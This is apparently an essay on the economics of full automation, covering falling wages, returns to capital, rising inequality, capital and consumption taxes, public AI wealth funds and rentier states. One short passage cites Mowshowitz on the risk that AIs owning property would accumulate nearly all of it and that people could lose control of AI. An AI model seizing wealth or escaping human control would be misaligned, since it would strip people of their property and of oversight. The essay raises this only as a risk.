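Every worker in these studies could, in principle, move to a job that machines couldn't do. Full automation would leave only the jobs that customers or the law require a person to do. The machines in the studies were also too small a part of the economy to raise interest rates, so employers could still cheaply finance tools and buildings for human workers.

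Wage data might not give much warning either. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for every unit of labor, and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of all tasks, reaching more than six times their starting level. They then fall by about 85% before automation reaches 91%. An economist who had data only from before the peak would see wages rising with automation.

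## Working out who owns the new wealth

If workers' share of income falls towards zero, most people will have to live on what they own or what others give them. How rich they become will depend on how much capital they start with, what return it earns and how much of that return they reinvest. In an economy that doubles every year or two, small differences in the share people reinvest can lead to large differences in wealth within a decade.

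### Two countries and three households

Suppose again that two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year. If the first reinvests all its output and the second only half, the first is 2.2 times as large after two years and 55 times as large after ten. If the first country also starts consuming half its output after two years, its people consume 2.2 times as much as their neighbors from then on, and within another year they make up for all the consumption they gave up.

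A head start has a similar effect. Binder notes that being two years ahead means four times the production if output doubles every year. If output doubles every 2.2 years, it means 1.9 times the production. Either advantage can disappear quickly. If the leader in the example above starts two years early but reinvests only half its output, a follower that reinvests everything catches up two years after starting.

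The same arithmetic applies to households. Suppose capital earns 59% a year and owners reinvest just over half of that, so the economy doubles every 2.2 years, as in the earlier estimate with delays and consumption. One household owns $100,000 of capital and has no wage. Two others start with no capital and each earn a steady $60,000 a year, but one saves a tenth of its wage and the other saves nothing. The table shows how much each household can spend per year.

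| Household | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 of capital, no wage | $27,000 | $134,000 | $660,000 |
| $60,000 wage, saves nothing | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| $60,000 wage, saves 10% of it | $54,000 | $74,000 | $173,000 |

The owner overtakes the household without savings after two and a half years. If the wage disappeared after five years, the household that saved $6,000 a year would have $74,000 of capital, while the household without savings would have none.

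These figures probably overstate the return on capital. Share prices may already reflect the growth investors expect, so $100,000 of shares could represent far less than $100,000 of machines. Robots would also lose value as they multiplied. In an interview with Patel, Trammell imagines a robot that can turn into 100 robots within a year. The owner's return is about 10,000% measured in robots, but much lower measured in things people want to buy if the price of robots is collapsing.

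### Why inequality could keep rising

Trammell and Patel apply this reasoning to whole societies in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Most economists think this process has corrected itself in the past, because extra capital lowered returns and raised wages. Trammell and Patel agree but think full automation would remove the correction.

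Ownership is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel estimate it at 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. For publicly traded shares it is at least about 0.9, since the wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorer half own 1%. If all income came from capital, income would become as unequal as ownership. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

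Many families' main asset is a home, which can't help make robots or computers. Land might become valuable for robot factories, but it is a small part of what most homes are worth. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Unequal ownership alone would make income inequality high but stable. Inequality would keep rising if some people persistently reinvested a larger share of their income than others. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn a 59% annual return, and one reinvests 80% of that return while the other reinvests 55%. After ten years, the first is 4.4 times as rich as the second. At a 5% return, the same difference in saving would make the first only 13% richer.

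Today, heirs often squander fortunes, and new entrepreneurs overtake old families. Trammell and Patel expect both to become less common. Trusts could stop heirs from spending their capital, and AI would do the work of entrepreneurs. A family that did spend its capital could never earn it back from wages.

Rich investors may also earn higher returns because they can buy into private companies, which held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. This part of the argument is weaker than the difference in saving. In the later interview with Patel, Trammell said that investing in the whole economy is still not very hard and that the leading AI companies will probably sell shares to the public soon.

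To limit inequality, Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they had expected to need themselves, so taxing inheritances should reduce saving by less than other taxes on capital do.

### Whether owners would keep earning so much

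Capital's share of income could rise a long way without reaching 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) explains that it approaches 100% only if machines replace people perfectly or if capital grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if its return always stays above what savers demand, and scarce land could eventually push that return lower. Rapid progress also makes equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% annual return, the hardware has to earn 33% a year before anyone buys more. Capital's share might then settle at 70% or 80%.

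Albrecht is right that the argument for a 100% capital share depends on extreme assumptions, but an 80% share would still make ownership matter far more than wages for most people. Land would limit growth only very late, as explained earlier. Obsolescence is a more serious problem for chips than for the buildings and machinery that make up most of the capital in a robot economy.

In a thought experiment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), the economist Garett Jones imagines capital becoming as plentiful as air. Nobody would pay for it, so its owners would earn nothing. The post calls this a reductio ad absurdum, not a prediction. Air is free because people already have all they can use, but a robot keeps its value as long as it can make something that somebody still wants.

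Competition could reduce the profits of AI companies without reducing the income of owners in general. Most of the gains from railroads went to people who bought and sold goods, not to the railroads. Alex Imas, who directs research on AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that AI might resemble electricity, which benefits its users more than it benefits power companies. Social media platforms, by contrast, kept much of the gain. Competition would therefore help determine whether an AI developer, a factory owner or a customer benefits, but most customers would still need an income.

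Workers could keep more of that income if human work stays scarce. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers people who get at most ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most one from human services. Once they have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, an extra robot is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend nearly all their money on human services. In this example, labor's share of income rises towards 100%, even though human services matter much less to them overall.

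Trammell doubts that this will happen, because many other things will stay scarce or keep attracting money:

- natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented products
- weapons, lawyers and advertising, which people buy to outdo rivals
- longer lives and newly invented goods

In the interview with Patel, he compares the prediction to that of a Mongolian centuries ago who expected people to run out of uses for horses, yogurt and yurts and spend everything on singers. But people invented new things to buy. A few owners who always want more could also come to dominate spending, because they would save the most. That outcome seems more likely than a return to a high labor share, but it depends on tastes that nobody can measure yet.

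Other critics doubt that today's property rights would last. In *Dos Capital*, a review of the debate, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that AIs allowed to own property would end up with nearly all of it, since they would be the best investors. It is also unclear why such AIs, or whoever controlled them, would respect a human's claim to a galaxy. If people lost control of AI, neither shares nor taxes would protect them, so every policy below assumes that a human government can still enforce its laws.

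### How taxes would affect wages and growth

As long as people still earn wages, a tax on capital could hurt them. Albrecht reasons that savers who insist on a certain after-tax return will invest less until the pre-tax return rises enough to provide it. If they insist on 4% and the government takes half of all capital income, companies have to earn 8% on their equipment. If the equipment also loses 8% of its value a year, the yearly cost of using it rises from 12% to 16% of its price. With capital's usual weight of one-third in production, wages eventually fall by about 13%. Even if workers received all the tax revenue, they would be slightly worse off.

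That is a good reason not to rely on heavy capital taxes before automation is nearly complete. After full automation, there would be few wages left to lose, and the tax would slow growth instead. The next table compares four policies in a robot economy that earns a return of 59% and follows the earlier saving rule, assuming that people spend whatever they receive and that capital can't leave the country.

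| Policy | Paid out at first, as a share of output | Doubling time | Paid out after ten years, as a multiple of starting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% tax on capital income | 20% | 2.8 years | 2.4 |
| Consumption tax raising the same amount at first | 20% | 2.1 years | 5.2 |
| Tax on all income from land and natural resources | 5% | 2.1 years | 1.3 |
| Public fund owning 20% of all capital | 9% | 2.1 years | 2.3 |

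A consumption tax with a constant rate doesn't reduce the reward for saving, so it leaves growth unchanged. But to raise 20% of output, it would have to take nearly half of what owners spend. It would also do little to spread ownership, because owners who reinvested nearly all their income would pay hardly any tax. Trammell and Patel add that owners who didn't trust the government to keep the rate constant would postpone spending until a year when it was lower.

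The economist Tom Holden, whose reply appears in *Dos Capital*, prefers a consumption tax because he thinks only inequality in consumption matters. But wealth can also buy political power, which weakens his argument. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites Korinek and Lockwood's finding that consumption taxes could work well while labor's share is declining but may fail after full automation. In the paper's own model, a consumption tax that pays for a basic income reduces inequality, though less than a tax on capital and AI would. Inequality rises in the model if the government spends the money on AI subsidies instead.

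Taxing land and minerals has the advantage that owners can't respond by producing less land or moving it abroad. Trammell and Patel reject such a tax as a way to contain inequality, because natural resources earn only about 5% of income. They are right about inequality, but 5% of a much larger economy could still support everyone. In an economy ten times as large as today's, that 5% would equal half of today's output.

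Other capital can move, and it could move much faster in a booming economy. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. If the investor puts all profits into the other country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after eight years at a return of 5%, but after only eight months at 59%. Robot factories would also be easier to relocate because they wouldn't need a local workforce. Trammell and Patel therefore want an international agreement, but they admit it would be hard to enforce. Today's tax havens are small enough to punish, but one with a robot economy might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

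### Cash payments, public funds and shares

A government can decide how to raise money separately from how to distribute it. Cash is the quickest way to help people who lose their jobs, but Imas warned in the interview with Patel that people who depend on a government check are at the mercy of whoever is in power. He sees shares as safer because their owners have property rights, but shares take time to produce an income, and somebody has to choose the right companies. Trammell suggests using a broad tax to buy shares at market prices and giving them to everyone. People could sell their shares, spend the money and be left with nothing, so Trammell and Patel think a spending limit might be necessary.

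A public fund avoids that problem by keeping the shares and paying out part of the income. To keep up with the economy in the table, it has to reinvest as much as other owners do. That leaves only about 45% of its income to pay out, so it would have to own 22% of all capital to pay out a tenth of output.

The most ambitious current proposal for such a fund is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. The largest AI companies would give the fund half their stock in a one-time tax (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The threshold for the tax is $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A 5% yearly dividend on the $7 trillion fund would pay each American about $1,000.

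To pay that dividend on half their stock, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders $700 billion a year, nearly as much as forecasters expected the five largest technology firms to invest in 2026. Otherwise the fund would have to sell shares. The fund would also own shares only in AI companies, so it could miss most of the gains if those gains went to makers of robots, steel or electricity.

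Under the bill, seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would control the fund's votes and could block decisions they thought would harm the public. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns that this would give them sweeping influence. A fund meant to spread the income from AI widely could therefore leave control of AI with a few people.

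Even so, 69% of respondents in one survey supported moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

Milder versions have support from industry and abroad. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake, including people who own no shares, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. But Sanders told NPR that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "not enthusiastic" about Sanders's version. In Britain, the member of parliament Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

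In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman suggests that AI companies may welcome the state as a shareholder because they want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that depended on AI dividends would have a reason to protect the companies that paid them. It would have less reason to favor them if its fund owned a small part of every industry.

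### What a tenth of a tenfold economy could pay for

If output grew tenfold, a tenth of it would equal everything the economy produces today. For the United States, that is about $85,000 a year per person. At the speeds estimated earlier, a tenfold increase would take 10 to 13 years from full automation. Mowshowitz concludes that a very small tax could make everyone rich if people stayed in control and could enforce it.

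This is correct about what would be affordable. But if owners reinvested 55% of output, a tenth of output would be more than a fifth of everything people consumed. The money also wouldn't buy all the same things as today, because beachfront land and human services would become expensive compared with machine-made goods.

The doubling-time calculation doesn't show that the new wealth would be shared. In a simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by 18%, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would without it. They benefit only if they own some of the capital or receive transfers. A tax high enough to stop automation would protect their wages, but the economy would lose the 18% gain in consumption.

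The calculation also doesn't settle who has control. People who received a tenth of output could be richer than they are today, while the owners of the other nine-tenths could decide what factories made, which candidates had money for campaigns and whether the payments continued. Mowshowitz would accept enormous inequality if everyone lived well, but he concedes that wealth tends to become power.

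### Differences between countries

Poor countries have been catching up partly because they have many workers who become much more productive with imported equipment. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to disappear once robots can do the work. A country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital it had to begin with. Minerals would help only a little, because natural resources account for little of the world's income and foreigners often own them, including about half of those in South Africa.

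The White House's 2026 *Economic Report of the President* raises the possibility of a second "Great Divergence", like the one that separated industrial countries from the rest of the world in the nineteenth century. Its chapter on AI, *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 exceeded $470 billion in the United States and was about $50 billion in the European Union. The chapter also notes that the EU's share of world output fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025.

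These numbers are weak evidence about a robot economy. The EU lost most of that share before modern AI existed, partly because poorer countries grew faster. The investment figures show where AI companies raised money, not who owns them, and a European pension fund can own American shares. The chapter also leaves AGI outside its scope and mostly considers AI that helps workers. Its question is still worth asking because full automation could widen the gaps between countries much faster than steam power did. If output doubled every 2.2 years, a country that started ten years late would have less than a twentieth of the output of an otherwise equal country that started on time.

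Late starters could shorten the delay by importing robots and copying working factories. They could also buy shares in the leading economies in advance. A fund that owned 0.1% of the world's capital and reinvested the same share of its returns as other owners would still own 0.1% after ten doublings. In the interview with Patel, Trammell put such investment ahead of retraining workers, though he would do both. That is sensible advice for a country with money to invest, but the poorest countries have the least to spare. They would also have to trust foreign governments not to seize their shares.

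### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power over their governments. Binder fears that full automation would end this dependence. Robot factories could supply both the revenue and the weapons, so a small country with enough factories could defeat a far more populous one.

Drago and Laine make a similar argument in The Intelligence Curse, comparing such governments to rentier states, which get their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes. Many of these states do less for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. In Equatorial Guinea, for example, little of the oil money reaches ordinary people, but Norway uses its oil wealth to pay for generous public services.

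Norway shows that resource wealth doesn't force a government to neglect its people. But it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so it is a poor guide to countries with weak institutions. Even the harshest oil states still need people to serve as police, soldiers and officials. A government that used robots for all these jobs would depend on its citizens less than any oil state does, so the comparison with oil states may understate the danger of neglect.

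Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They think democracies would find it easier to redistribute wealth once high incomes were no longer needed to encourage hard work. They also suggest that people could keep some power even if they weren't needed for production, because small groups might still be able to do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses. A reader replied that viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that governments would respond by controlling their populations more tightly. This objection is convincing. Elections, courts and human control of the armed forces look like better protection, and citizens have the best chance of securing them while governments still need their work and taxes.
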